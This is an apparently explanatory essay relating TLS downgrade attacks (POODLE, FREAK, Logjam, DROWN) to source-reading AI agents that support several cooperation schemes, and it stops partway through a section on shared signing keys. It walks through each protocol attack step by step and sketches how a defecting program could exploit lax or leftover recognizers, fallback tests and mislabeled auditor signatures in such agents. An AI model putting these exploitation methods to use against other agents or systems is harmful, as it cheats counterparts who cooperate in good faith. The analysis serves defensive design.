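# Downgrade attacks on security protocols as a precedent for AI agents that support several cooperation schemes

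## How protocols agree on a version and how programs recognise a cooperator

A downgrade attack is interference that makes two parties use a weaker option than they would have chosen without it. The well-known examples come from the protocols that protect internet traffic. A browser and a web server each support several versions of the same protocol, some old and breakable, and must agree on one at the start of every connection. An attacker who can influence that choice can make them use a breakable version instead of having to break the best one.

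AI agents may eventually face a similar choice. Suppose an agent can read a counterpart's source code before deciding whether to cooperate, and its designer gave it two tests. The strict test searches for a mathematical proof that the counterpart will cooperate. The lax test looks for a few lines of code that cooperative programs usually contain. Passing either test is enough. The agent then meets a program that contains the expected lines but never runs them, and defects. The program fails the strict test because no proof of its cooperation exists, but it passes the lax one, so the agent cooperates and the program benefits at the agent's expense. Making the strict test stricter would not prevent this, because the program only needs to pass the lax one.

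That outcome looks a lot like a downgrade attack. The details of both settings determine whether it is one and whether the remedies that protocol designers found would also protect such an agent.

### How a connection settles on a version

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts traffic to any web address beginning with "https". It grew out of an older protocol, Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). The versions, oldest first, are SSL 2.0 and 3.0 and then TLS 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The current specification of the newest version is by Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*. Before any content travels, the client (a browser, say) and the server run a handshake, which in TLS 1.3 goes roughly like this:

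1. The client sends a ClientHello. This message contains a random number, the protocol versions the client accepts, and a list of cipher suites in order of preference. A cipher suite is a named bundle of algorithms. In TLS 1.3 it specifies the cipher that will encrypt the traffic and a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint.
2. The server answers with a ServerHello, which names one version and one cipher suite. If the two sides have nothing in common, the server must abort. If the server names a suite that the client never offered, the client must abort.
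3. The two sides establish a shared key. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman, both work in a public mathematical group with a public element g. The client picks a secret x and sends g^x, the server picks a secret y and sends g^y, and each can then compute g^(xy). An eavesdropper sees g^x and g^y but would have to recover x or y, which is infeasible in a large, well-chosen group and quite feasible in a small one.
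4. The server proves its identity with a certificate and a signature over the handshake, and both sides send a Finished message. This contains a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that only a holder of the right key can compute, over the transcript, meaning the full record of the handshake messages. If somebody deleted the strong options from the ClientHello on its way, the client's transcript and the server's transcript differ, the checksums fail to match, and the connection ends.

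The client has to send its offer before the two sides share a key, so nothing protects the offer in transit. The Finished check comes later and is only as strong as the key that the handshake has just produced. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) shows how much this mattered in TLS 1.0 to 1.2, where the server signed the random numbers and the key-exchange values but not the chosen cipher suite. That left the Finished messages as the main defence, and an attacker who could make a connection use a breakable group, and break it quickly enough, could forge them. In TLS 1.3 the server's signature also covers the client's offer and the server's choice.

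Bhargavan and colleagues call the version, algorithms and parameters that a connection ends up using its mode. They define a downgrade attack as one in which an adversary interferes with the negotiation so that two honest parties complete the exchange in a weaker mode than they would have used on their own. The adversary is a man-in-the-middle, who can read, change and block the messages between them. Downgrade attacks such as POODLE, FREAK and Logjam have worked against real TLS deployments.

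### Why the old versions are still there

The obvious remedy is to delete the weak options, but server operators have been slow to do it. Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, attributes this mainly to worries about interoperability, and also to legacy systems and small devices that cannot run newer algorithms. *What's in a Downgrade?* (2018), a survey of fifteen published attacks on TLS, also gives backward compatibility as the main reason. The incentives favour keeping an old version, because operators who drop it hear from visitors who can no longer connect, and those who keep it notice nothing until an attack comes.

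Supporting several options also has advantages. Bhargavan and colleagues point out that when researchers published new flaws in TLS, operators could switch off the weak algorithms in their settings because stronger ones were already in place. Where a protocol offers too little choice, application developers improvise with fallback, in which a client tries the newest version and, if the connection fails, tries again with an older one. A client may need several attempts to reach some badly written old servers, which break off the connection when they are offered a version they do not support. But an attacker can also cause the connection to fail and so make the client downgrade, which is why Rescorla marks the practice as "NOT RECOMMENDED".

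The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets these standards, has formally deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1, partly because removing old code leaves less to attack and less to misconfigure (*Abstract of RFC 8996*). Rescorla's specification forbids negotiating a version below TLS 1.2 for any reason.

How far practice has followed depends on what one counts. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) crawled the million most popular sites and recorded one version for each. It found TLS 1.3 on 576,464 sites, TLS 1.2 on 70,395 and TLS 1.0 on 106. Scans of the whole public internet show more support for old versions. *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) reported that around 22% of web servers still supported TLS 1.0 and 1.1 at the end of 2024. A year later, *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025* (Kopriva, 2025) found a little over a million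 servers that supported SSL 3.0, a protocol from 1996, and about 145,000 that supported SSL 2.0. Part of the gap arises because the wider scans include the settings pages of home routers and similar devices. Another part arises because Helme's figures show the version a site settles on with an up-to-date visitor, while Kopriva's show every version a server would accept, which is what matters to a downgrade attacker.

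### A game between programs that read each other

The agent with two tests belongs to a different field, the theory of program games. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. The payoffs used throughout are those of Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, with player 1's payoff first:

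| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Here, exploiting an agent means defecting against it while it cooperates, which gives the exploiter 4 and the victim 0.

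In the program game, each player submits a computer program that takes the source code of the other player's program as input and outputs an action. Here p(q) is the action that program p outputs when given program q. If the players submit p and q, their actions are p(q) and q(p), and the table gives the payoffs. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

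Oesterheld told the podcast host Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that this kind of game is a fairly literal model of what could happen when different parties build and deploy AI systems. A charity that uses an AI system to divide up its donations could publish the system's code, and another charity's system could read it before committing money to a joint project. Language models already play such games in experiments. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they write their strategies as Python programs, and each program receives the opponent's code.

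### Five programs that can cooperate

The oldest solution goes back to the 1980s. Oesterheld calls it Cooperate with Copies:

```
CooperateWithCopies(opponent):
    if opponent is identical to CooperateWithCopies:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

Two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. But the program cooperates only with a character-by-character copy of itself. It defects against a copy with one extra space, or one written as "if different, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if identical, cooperate, else defect". Two designers who have never spoken to each other will almost never produce the same text.

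Later programs test what the opponent does rather than how its author wrote it. DUPOC stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its search runs over proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is rich enough to express statements about computer programs:

```
DUPOC(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(DUPOC) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
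```

It is not obvious what happens when DUPOC meets DUPOC. Each cooperates only on a proof that the other will, and mutual defection looks every bit as consistent as mutual cooperation. A result from logic, Löb's theorem, settles the matter. Let Prov(P) be the statement that PA proves P. Then, for any statement P:

*If PA proves "Prov(P) implies P", then PA proves P.*

Let P be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with DUPOC. A proof of P would make DUPOC cooperate, and so make P true. PA can prove this implication from the code alone. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so P has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

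*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the same program FairBot and shows that the argument still holds when the two copies are written in different programming languages, and even when they use somewhat different proof systems. No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so DUPOC as written above is not quite a program. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) therefore uses DUPOC(k), which checks every possible proof of up to k characters and then stops. With k = 10 it would find nothing and defect against everyone. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, which implies that two copies still cooperate if k is large enough.

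CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", is a variant by Critch and colleagues that settles for a weaker statement:

```
CIMCIC(opponent):
    if PA proves "if CIMCIC(opponent) = Cooperate,
                  then opponent(CIMCIC) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

The weaker statement is still enough to keep CIMCIC safe. It cooperates only after proving that its cooperation implies the opponent's, so whenever it cooperates, the opponent does too.

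Both programs are also generous to opponents who give them no reason to be. Against CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, DUPOC cooperates and gets 3 when it could have had 4. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues introduced, fixes this with one more condition. It requires evidence that the opponent would not cooperate with just anybody, and the test case is DefectBot, a program that always defects. Oesterheld's version has a threshold θ, so that it can deal with opponents that act at random:

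```
PrudentBot_θ(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot_θ) = Cooperate"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = Defect
                        with probability at least θ":
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

PA+1 is PA plus the assumption that PA is free of contradictions. The second search needs this assumption to show that DUPOC defects against DefectBot. If PA contained a contradiction, it would prove everything, and DUPOC would find a "proof" that DefectBot cooperates.

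The last program dispenses with proofs and simply runs the opponent. Done naively this never ends, because each program runs the other, which runs the first again. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot breaks the loop by cooperating outright with a small probability ε:

```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    return opponent(εGroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies meet, each call has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain averages 1/ε calls (20 for ε = 0.05). It always ends in an outright "cooperate", which both copies then pass back up. The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. DefectBot gets 4 points from it with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. This is no more than the 3 points from honest cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3, so defecting brings no advantage. Oesterheld also proved that, for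 suitable ε and θ, all of these programs except Cooperate with Copies cooperate with one another.

### Recognizers, and what makes one sound

Each of these programs follows a scheme, one agreed way for source-reading programs to establish mutual cooperation, such as exact matching, proof search or simulation. The part of an agent that tests whether a counterpart qualifies under one scheme is a recognizer. In Cooperate with Copies the recognizer is the comparison of two texts, and in DUPOC it is the search for a proof. An agent whose designer wants it to get along with many kinds of counterpart might contain several recognizers and cooperate if at least one of them accepts. Such an agent is a multi-scheme cooperator:

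```
MultiScheme(opponent):
    for each recognizer R in the list:
        if R accepts opponent:
            return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

A recognizer is sound if it accepts only programs that cooperate with the whole agent containing it. That is, if a recognizer R inside an agent M accepts a program p, then p(M) = Cooperate. This definition is modelled on Critch and colleagues' short argument that nobody can exploit DUPOC. DUPOC cooperates only if it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and if the proof system proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if no program defects against it while it cooperates.

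A multi-scheme agent can lose out when it accepts a program that checks the whole agent's source code, even if nobody intends an attack. Suppose a designer wants the agent and Cooperate with Copies to cooperate with each other, and adds that program's source code to the agent's list of texts to accept. The agent now cooperates, but Cooperate with Copies compares the agent's whole code with its own, finds a difference and defects, so the agent gets 0 and its counterpart gets 4. Barasz and colleagues warn that such a list should contain only programs that would cooperate back with the agent that has the list.

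Proof search can go wrong in the same way. If a larger agent M uses an unchanged copy of DUPOC's test, the test still searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC, not with M. A program that cooperates only with DUPOC will pass the test and then defect against M. The fix is to search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with M, which is possible because a program can have access to its own source code. A test that is sound in one agent may be unsound in another, so its soundness has to be established for each agent that uses it.

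By the strict definition, the simulation test in ε-grounded FairBot isn't sound, because it accepts any program with probability ε. Against DefectBot, this lowers its owner's average payoff from 1 to 1 − ε, a small and known loss. Other tests fail with no such limit. Filan took part in a tournament of source-reading programs in which many entrants cooperated on seeing a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, from around 2014, in which, as far as he remembered, the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. This is the lax test from the opening example, and it seems to have failed as expected.

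### Where the comparison might hold

By analogy, schemes correspond to modes, a multi-scheme cooperator corresponds to a server that still accepts old versions, and a program that can pass only the laxest recognizer corresponds to an attacker who steers a connection into the weakest mode. No published work seems to make this comparison directly, and because it is only an analogy, a theorem about key exchange proves nothing about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The analogy is also imperfect because a downgrade attack, as Bhargavan and colleagues define it, has two honest parties and an adversary between them, while the opening example has only two parties, one of which is the adversary.

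The precedent can be read in three ways. The most pessimistic view is that an agent that accepts several schemes is about as safe as its worst recogniser, however good the others are, as the history of TLS illustrates. A more relaxed view is that protocols failed because attackers could tamper with the choice of option, not because there were many options, and that they became much safer once the parties could check afterwards that nobody had tampered with it. Agents could then support as many schemes as they like, provided something authenticates the choice among them. The third view is that the precedent doesn't apply to an agent whose recognisers are all sound. Every program that such an agent accepts, under any scheme, does cooperate with it, so there is no weak option for an attacker to force.

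Four disagreements separate these views. The first is about who the attacker is, because checking a transcript protects two honest parties from an outsider but may do nothing against a dishonest counterpart. The second is whether the recognizers people can build are sound enough to combine, since a recognizer that is sound for one agent may be unsound for another. The third is whether a counterpart that cooperates under every scheme can still pick the one whose terms suit it best, which would be a kind of downgrade without defection. The fourth is whether refusing every weak scheme is worth the lost payoff. Refusing makes an agent harder to exploit, but the agent gets 1 instead of 3 each time it turns away an honest counterpart that supports only weak schemes.

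## The case that one weak option endangers every connection

Operators had a decent argument for keeping old options in TLS. The handshake should settle on the strongest option that both sides support, so a browser that accepts only strong options should be safe even with a server that also accepts very weak ones. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) describe this expectation in *A Messy State of the Union* and add that it holds only if the software combines its options correctly, which turned out to be hard.

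Between 2014 and 2016, researchers published four attacks that contradicted the expectation. Together they make a strong case for the pessimistic view, because each needed less help from the victim than the one before. In POODLE, the browser would use the weak option. In FREAK, the browser never offered the weak option, but a bug made it accept one anyway. Logjam needed no bug, and DROWN worked even against browsers that did not support the weak protocol at all. All four were demonstrations, so the figures below show what an attacker could have done, not how often anyone did it.

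### Retrying down to SSL 3.0

*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014), a Google security advisory, describes an attack on SSL 3.0 called POODLE, short for "Padding Oracle On Downgraded Legacy Encryption". SSL 3.0 had been obsolete for almost 15 years, but many browsers and servers still accepted it so that they could work with old equipment.

The version negotiation inside the handshake was not the problem. It was authenticated, and a browser and server that both supported TLS 1.2 would normally have ended up using it. But browsers also used fallback, and an attacker who controls the network can trigger it:

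1. The browser sends a ClientHello that offers TLS 1.2. The attacker breaks the connection.
2. The browser tries again with TLS 1.1 and then with TLS 1.0, in case it has met one of the badly written old servers. The attacker breaks those connections too.
3. The browser offers SSL 3.0. The attacker lets this handshake through untouched.

The attacker forges nothing in the last handshake. The browser offers SSL 3.0 as its best version and the server receives that offer, so their transcripts agree and the Finished check succeeds. The check covers only one handshake at a time, so it does not detect the tampering in the three before it. *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014), a post by a Google engineer on the blog ImperialViolet, calls the negotiation mechanism "perfectly good" and blames the browsers for breaking it with their retries.

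Once the connection is down to SSL 3.0, the attacker can start to decrypt it. The usual prize is a cookie, the short secret by which a website recognises a logged-in user. SSL 3.0 can encrypt in a mode called cipher-block chaining, which cuts a message into blocks of, say, 16 bytes. Let C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₙ be the encrypted blocks, D the decryption function under the connection's key, and ⊕ the exclusive-or, a bitwise operation that cancels itself if one applies it twice. The server recovers the i-th block of plaintext as

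Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁.

Most messages don't fill the last block exactly, so the sender adds padding. The final byte gives the number of padding bytes in front of it. SSL 3.0 leaves the contents of those other bytes open, and the MAC that protects the message does not cover them, so the server has no way of noticing that somebody has changed them. The attacker exploits this gap as follows:

1. A script on any web page that the victim visits makes the browser send requests to the target site. The browser attaches the cookie to each. The script cannot read the cookie, but it controls the length of the address in front of it and of the text behind it.
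2. The attacker picks these lengths so that the padding fills the whole last block, Cₙ, and the first unknown byte of the cookie is the final byte of an earlier block, Cᵢ.
3. As the request crosses the network, the attacker overwrites Cₙ with a copy of Cᵢ.
4. The server decrypts the last block to D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cₙ₋₁. If the final byte of the result happens to be 15, the server discards the block as padding, finds the message and its MAC intact, and accepts the request. The chance of this is 1 in 256. Otherwise it almost certainly rejects the request, and the attacker tries again with a new one.
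5. When the server accepts, the attacker knows that the final byte of D(Cᵢ) is 15 ⊕ (final byte of Cₙ₋₁). By the formula above, the cookie byte is therefore 15 ⊕ (final byte of Cₙ₋₁) ⊕ (final byte of Cᵢ₋₁). The attacker can read both of those blocks off the network.
6. The script makes the address one byte shorter and the text behind the cookie one byte longer, which moves the next byte of the cookie into position.

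Each byte takes 256 requests on average, so a 16-byte cookie takes around 4,100, plus at most 16 at the start to find the cookie's length.

The same trick almost never works against TLS, which prescribes the value of every padding byte. ImperialViolet puts the chance that a copied block would pass as padding there at 1 in 2⁶⁴ or 1 in 2¹²⁸, depending on the block size. Both parties supported and preferred a protocol that resisted this attack, yet the victim still lost the cookie. Möller and colleagues note that disabling SSL 3.0 at either end stops the attack completely, so a browser that refused it was safe from POODLE whatever the server accepted. They also proposed a way for a client to mark its retries as retries. Refusing the weak option did not give a browser the same protection against the next three attacks.

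### Export-grade cryptography

Those three attacks all exploit deliberate weaknesses in the protocol that American law required. When Netscape invented SSL in the early 1990s, the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, so software for foreign customers could use RSA keys of at most 512 bits. An RSA public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor N can decrypt the messages. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Attack of the week* (2015), describes the limit as a compromise that would let the National Security Agency (NSA) read the traffic while supposedly leaving it safe enough for business.

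American servers had to support clients with strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad. According to Green, this is why the designers of SSL used cipher-suite negotiation, so the negotiation included a deliberately breakable option from the beginning.

The government relaxed the export rules in 2000, a year after researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA number. TLS 1.1 later deprecated the export suites, but the code for them stayed in the libraries. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) lists three building blocks that the rules had weakened, each of which became the basis of an attack. FREAK exploited 512-bit RSA, Logjam exploited 512-bit Diffie–Hellman, and DROWN exploited ciphers with 40-bit keys.

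Until 2015 few people worried about export cipher suites, and Green's *Attack of the week* gives three reasons. Modern browsers did not offer the suites, hardly any servers seemed to accept them, and factoring a new 512-bit number for every connection looked like too much work for an attacker. FREAK showed that none of these reasons was safe to rely on.

### A weak key that the browser never asked for

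In an ordinary RSA handshake the server sends a certificate with its long-term public key, typically 2,048 bits long. The client invents a secret, encrypts it with that key and sends it back, and both sides derive their encryption keys from the secret. An export handshake has one extra message, the ServerKeyExchange, in which the server supplies a temporary 512-bit key and signs it with the long-term one. FREAK ("Factoring RSA Export Keys") smuggles this extra message into an ordinary handshake. In the 2015 preprint of their paper, Beurdouche and colleagues set out the attack roughly like this:

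1. The client offers an ordinary RSA suite. The attacker changes the offer to export RSA and forwards it.
2. The server agrees to export RSA. The attacker changes the answer back to ordinary RSA.
3. The server sends its certificate and then the signed 512-bit key. The attacker passes both on unchanged.
4. The client ought to stop here, because an ordinary RSA handshake contains no such second message. Because of a bug, it silently replaces the strong key from the certificate with the weak one.
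5. The client encrypts its secret with the weak key. The attacker, who has factored that key, decrypts the secret, computes every key of the connection and forges the server's Finished message.

From then on the attacker can read the traffic and write into it, while the client treats the connection as a normal one to the right server. The bug was in OpenSSL, which Android's browser used, and in Apple's library, which Safari used. Microsoft's library turned out to have it too. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who tracked the flaw from the University of Michigan, listed Chrome for Windows and then-current versions of Firefox as safe, but most phone browsers were vulnerable.

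Beurdouche and colleagues report that more than 25% of HTTPS servers still accepted export RSA, contrary to the belief that servers had dropped export suites. Durumeric and colleagues give figures for 3 March 2015, the day of the announcement: 26.3% of all HTTPS servers, 36.7% of those with certificates that browsers trust, and 9.6% of those at the million most popular domains. The NSA's website also accepted export RSA, and the researchers used it for their demonstration.

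Factoring the keys was also affordable. The preprint estimated that a 512-bit key could be factored "at most in weeks", but Green's *Attack of the week* reports that Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania factored several on computers rented from Amazon, each in about 7.5 hours and for $104. An attacker also didn't have to factor a new key for each connection. Generating RSA keys is slow, so many servers made one export key when they started and used it until they next restarted, often for days. Some keys were even more widespread. A team at Royal Holloway, University of London, scanned the internet a week after the announcement and found one 512-bit modulus 28,394 times, according to Help Net Security. Factoring it at Heninger's price would cost less than half a cent per appearance.

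The origin of the bug matters to the argument about agents at least as much as the cost. Beurdouche and colleagues explain it with an invented example in which one cipher suite requires the client to receive message A and then B, and another requires C and then D. A programmer who wants to reuse code writes a client that accepts A or C, followed by B or D. That client handles both suites correctly, but it also accepts A followed by D, a protocol that nobody has designed or analysed. The team sent sequences of this kind to eight TLS libraries and found serious flaws in six. On Java's server, the tests flagged 46 of 94 wrong sequences. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*, says that in FREAK, too, programmers had implemented each cipher correctly and the trouble came from the interaction between them.

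Pessimists can cite Logjam in response to the objection that FREAK was a fixable bug, which vendors did fix within weeks.

### A genuine signature on the wrong option

Logjam does to Diffie–Hellman what FREAK did to RSA, except that the client follows the protocol throughout. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) describe the attack and the experiments they ran in early 2015 in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. In this form of Diffie–Hellman, the server chooses a prime p and a number g, picks a secret y, and sends p, g and the remainder when g^y is divided by p. The export version differs only in limiting p to 512 bits.

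The server signs these values, but in TLS 1.0 to 1.2 the signature leaves out the cipher suite, and an export message has the same structure as an ordinary one. An attacker can therefore do the following:

1. The client offers ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The attacker rewrites the offer so that it contains only the export version.
2. The server accepts the export version and signs a message with a 512-bit prime.
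3. The attacker changes the name of the suite in the ServerHello back to the ordinary one and forwards the signed message as it is.
4. The client checks the signature, which is genuine, and carries on with the small prime.
5. The attacker works out y from g^y, derives the keys and forges the server's Finished message.

By step 4 the client and the server have different transcripts, but the Finished check cannot detect the difference because its key comes from the 512-bit exchange. Bhargavan explains in *Protecting TLS from Legacy Crypto* that the downgrade protection of TLS 1.2 depends on parameters that an attacker can downgrade.

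The main difficulty for the attacker is recovering y while the client waits. For a single target, this is harder than factoring an RSA number of the same length. But most of the work depends only on the prime p, so an attacker can do it in advance and reuse the results against everyone who uses that prime. Adrian and colleagues did this for the two most popular 512-bit primes. Each took seven days, with 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for the first stages and a 36-machine cluster for the longest stage. After that, breaking an individual connection took a median of 70 seconds on one server, compared with about four days to factor a single 512-bit RSA key on the same machine.

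Seventy seconds is still longer than most browsers will wait, but the team found several ways around this. Firefox would wait indefinitely if the attacker kept sending it harmless warning messages, each of which reset its timer. Command-line tools such as curl and git waited a long time by default. Some browsers also had a feature called False Start, which sends the first request before the server's Finished message arrives. The attacker could record that request and decrypt it later, even though the handshake would never complete.

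Of the 539,000 HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains, about 45,000 (8.4%) accepted the export version. Of those, 82% used the same prime, which the developers of the Apache web server had written into many of its versions. Another 10% used a second prime, and the rest used 463 others. Some accounts of Logjam give 80% instead of 82%, apparently by rounding. Some 37,000 sites, or about 7% of popular HTTPS sites, therefore shared the most common prime, and one week of computation was enough to threaten them.

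Sharing primes also weakened an option that nobody had labelled as weak. Many servers in 2015 used 1,024-bit primes, which no export rule had weakened. Adrian and colleagues estimate that a government could plausibly afford the precomputation for one prime of that size, and that doing it for the most common one would let the government eavesdrop on 18% of popular HTTPS sites. That prime was an attractive target because so many servers used it, and it would have been a poor one if only a single server had.

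A client could at least partly protect itself from Logjam by refusing short primes, and browser makers soon adopted that policy. A client could do much less to protect itself from DROWN.

### Reading TLS 1.2 through a mail server

By 2016 hardly any modern client supported SSL 2.0, so leaving it enabled on a server seemed harmless. The only people at risk seemed to be those whose clients supported nothing better. For them, according to the common wisdom summarized in slides by Aviram and colleagues, SSL 2.0 was still better than no encryption. Mail server operators found this argument especially persuasive.

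DROWN ("Decrypting RSA using Obsolete and Weakened eNcryption") shows that support for an old protocol can endanger connections that don't use it. The victim uses TLS 1.2 with RSA key exchange. In the general form of the attack, the attacker records the victim's connection without interfering with it, then queries another server that still supports SSL 2.0 and has the same RSA key.

The questions rely on a property of RSA. If N and e make up the public key, the encryption of a message m is c = m^e mod N. Multiply c by s^e, for any number s, and the result is a valid encryption of m·s. So the attacker can produce encryptions of numbers related to m without knowing m. The attack, in Aviram and colleagues' version for a 2,048-bit key, then goes like this:

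1. The attacker records about 1,000 TLS connections. Each contains a secret m that the client encrypted for the server.
2. The attacker multiplies one of these ciphertexts by some s^e and sends the product to the SSL 2.0 server, as if it belonged to a new connection with an export cipher.
3. The server decrypts it and immediately answers with a message encrypted under a key made from the result. Only five bytes of that key are secret, because of the export rules, so the attacker finds them by trying all 2⁴⁰ possibilities.
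4. The attacker sends the same ciphertext again. If the decrypted number had the proper format, the server arrives at the same five bytes as before. If it did not, the server makes up random bytes, and these differ from one time to the next.
5. The comparison tells the attacker whether m·s has the proper format and, if it has, what its last five bytes are. Each positive answer narrows down m. After roughly 20,000 questions, or 40,000 connections, the attacker knows the secret of one of the 1,000 recorded connections and can decrypt it.

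Cryptographers had introduced the random bytes in step 4 to stop an attack from 1998, but in SSL 2.0 these bytes reveal the answer to the attacker. The team ran the full computation, about 2⁵⁰ trial decryptions, on rented Amazon machines in under eight hours for $440. Decrypting one connection in a thousand is enough if that connection contains a password.

In the paper's scans, about 17% of HTTPS servers supported SSL 2.0, but 33% were vulnerable because many operators had used the same key on another machine that supported SSL 2.0. That machine often handled mail, and 28% of servers on the main port for mail between servers accepted SSL 2.0. Some operators thought they had switched the protocol off when they had not. In 2010 the OpenSSL developers took the SSL 2.0 suites off the default list but left the protocol's code in place, and a bug let clients select suites that the server did not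 list.

A second bug in OpenSSL allowed a faster version of the attack, which took less than a minute on one processor core and threatened 26% of HTTPS servers. Aviram and colleagues also found a way to use the SSL 2.0 server to forge signatures. With more work, an attacker could use this method to impersonate a site to any browser that supported QUIC, a newer protocol from Google, even if the site had never supported QUIC.

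The general form of DROWN leaves the connection in the mode that both parties wanted, so it isn't a downgrade attack by the definition that Bhargavan and colleagues gave. This supports the case that one weak option endangers every connection, since even a perfect check of the negotiation would have found nothing to report. A separate key for each protocol would have helped, but the DROWN paper notes that no widely supported method existed for tying a certificate to one protocol. Still, "every connection" is an overstatement, because the general form could not affect a server whose key was never used with SSL 2.0. The faster version affected more servers, because an attacker could use it to impersonate a server if any name on its certificate also appeared on another trusted certificate with an exposed key.

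### The same failures in an agent

The step from these attacks to agents that read source code is an analogy, but the starting point needs none. Take a multi-scheme cooperator with n recognizers. Let Eᵢ be the set of programs that recognizer i accepts and that nevertheless defect against the agent. The programs that can exploit the agent are then

E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ.

A good recognizer has a small Eᵢ, which may even be empty, but it doesn't shrink the others. The agent is at best as safe as its worst recognizer, and it is less safe than that if two poor recognizers accept different exploiters. The pessimistic view is therefore correct for an agent built this way. It leaves open whether any of the sets must contain exploiters. The four attacks help with that question because each suggests a way for exploiters to get into a set that the designer believed was empty.

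**A weaker test after the strong one fails.** The counterpart of POODLE is an agent that falls back:

```
FallbackAgent(opponent):
    if a proof of up to k characters shows
       "opponent(FallbackAgent) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    if opponent contains the expected lines:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

The designer has the same motive as the browser makers. Some honest programs cooperate but have no proof of it within k characters, and the second test accepts them. But every defector also fails the first test, because a reliable proof system cannot prove that a defector cooperates. An exploiter of FallbackAgent therefore reaches the weak option by default, whereas the POODLE attacker had to break three connections first.

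A more careful designer might let the agent also look for a proof that the opponent defects, and use the second test only if neither search finds a proof. The exploiter could respond by making its code so complicated that no proof of either kind fits into k characters. This is closer to the original attack, because the strong option now fails for a reason that also occurs without an attacker. The second test examines only a few lines of the program, and the rest, which contains the defection, is equivalent to the padding in the original attack.

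**A leftover recognizer that nobody meant to use.** Suppose that developers once needed to try out unfinished agents on each other, and wrote a scheme called "trial" whose recognizer accepts everything. Before release they took it off the list of enabled schemes:

```
enabled = {proof search}

LabelAgent(opponent):
    scheme = the label on opponent's first line
    if recognizer[scheme] accepts opponent:
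        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

The program never checks the opponent's label against the list. It runs whichever recognizer the label names, just as the FREAK clients used whichever kind of key an incoming message called for. A defector with "trial" on its first line gets 4 points and LabelAgent gets 0. One line that rejects any label not on the list would fix this, but a reviewer who looked only at the settings would not know that the line was missing.

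Agents would be worse off than browsers in one respect. The flaws that Beurdouche and colleagues found had gone unnoticed for years, but in a program game the opponent receives the agent's source code, including the leftover recognizer, before it acts.

**Evidence for one scheme can be accepted under another.** Reading a program thoroughly takes a lot of work, so agents might rely on an auditor who examines programs and signs the results. The auditor might offer two services. The strict one requires a proof that the program cooperates with a particular agent. The weaker one, which older agents still use, requires only that the program cooperate in a hundred trial games. If both signatures cover only the program's text and the word "cooperates", a program that passed only the trial games can use its signature to satisfy an agent that requires the proof. This works even if the auditor is honest,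 the signature is genuine and the agent checks it correctly, because the signed statement, as in Logjam, doesn't identify which option it belongs to.

The larger agent that uses the unmodified copy of DUPOC's test, described earlier, makes a similar mistake even though no auditor is involved. It relies on a proof that is valid but is about a different agent.

Attackers might also be able to reuse their work against many AI agents. Finding a program that behaves well in a hundred trial games and badly afterwards may be hard, but once somebody has found one, it works against every agent that trusts the same auditor. Similarly, a week spent on Apache's prime worked against every server that used that prime.

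**Keys or commitments shared across schemes.** A program game assumes that the code a player reads is the code that will run. Real organisations need some assurance of this, and a natural choice is a signed commitment, in which the operator signs the statement "we are running this program". Suppose an operator has two services that issue such commitments with the same key. The new service checks carefully that a request comes from the operator's own engineers. The old one, which a few long-standing partners still need, requires only a short password.

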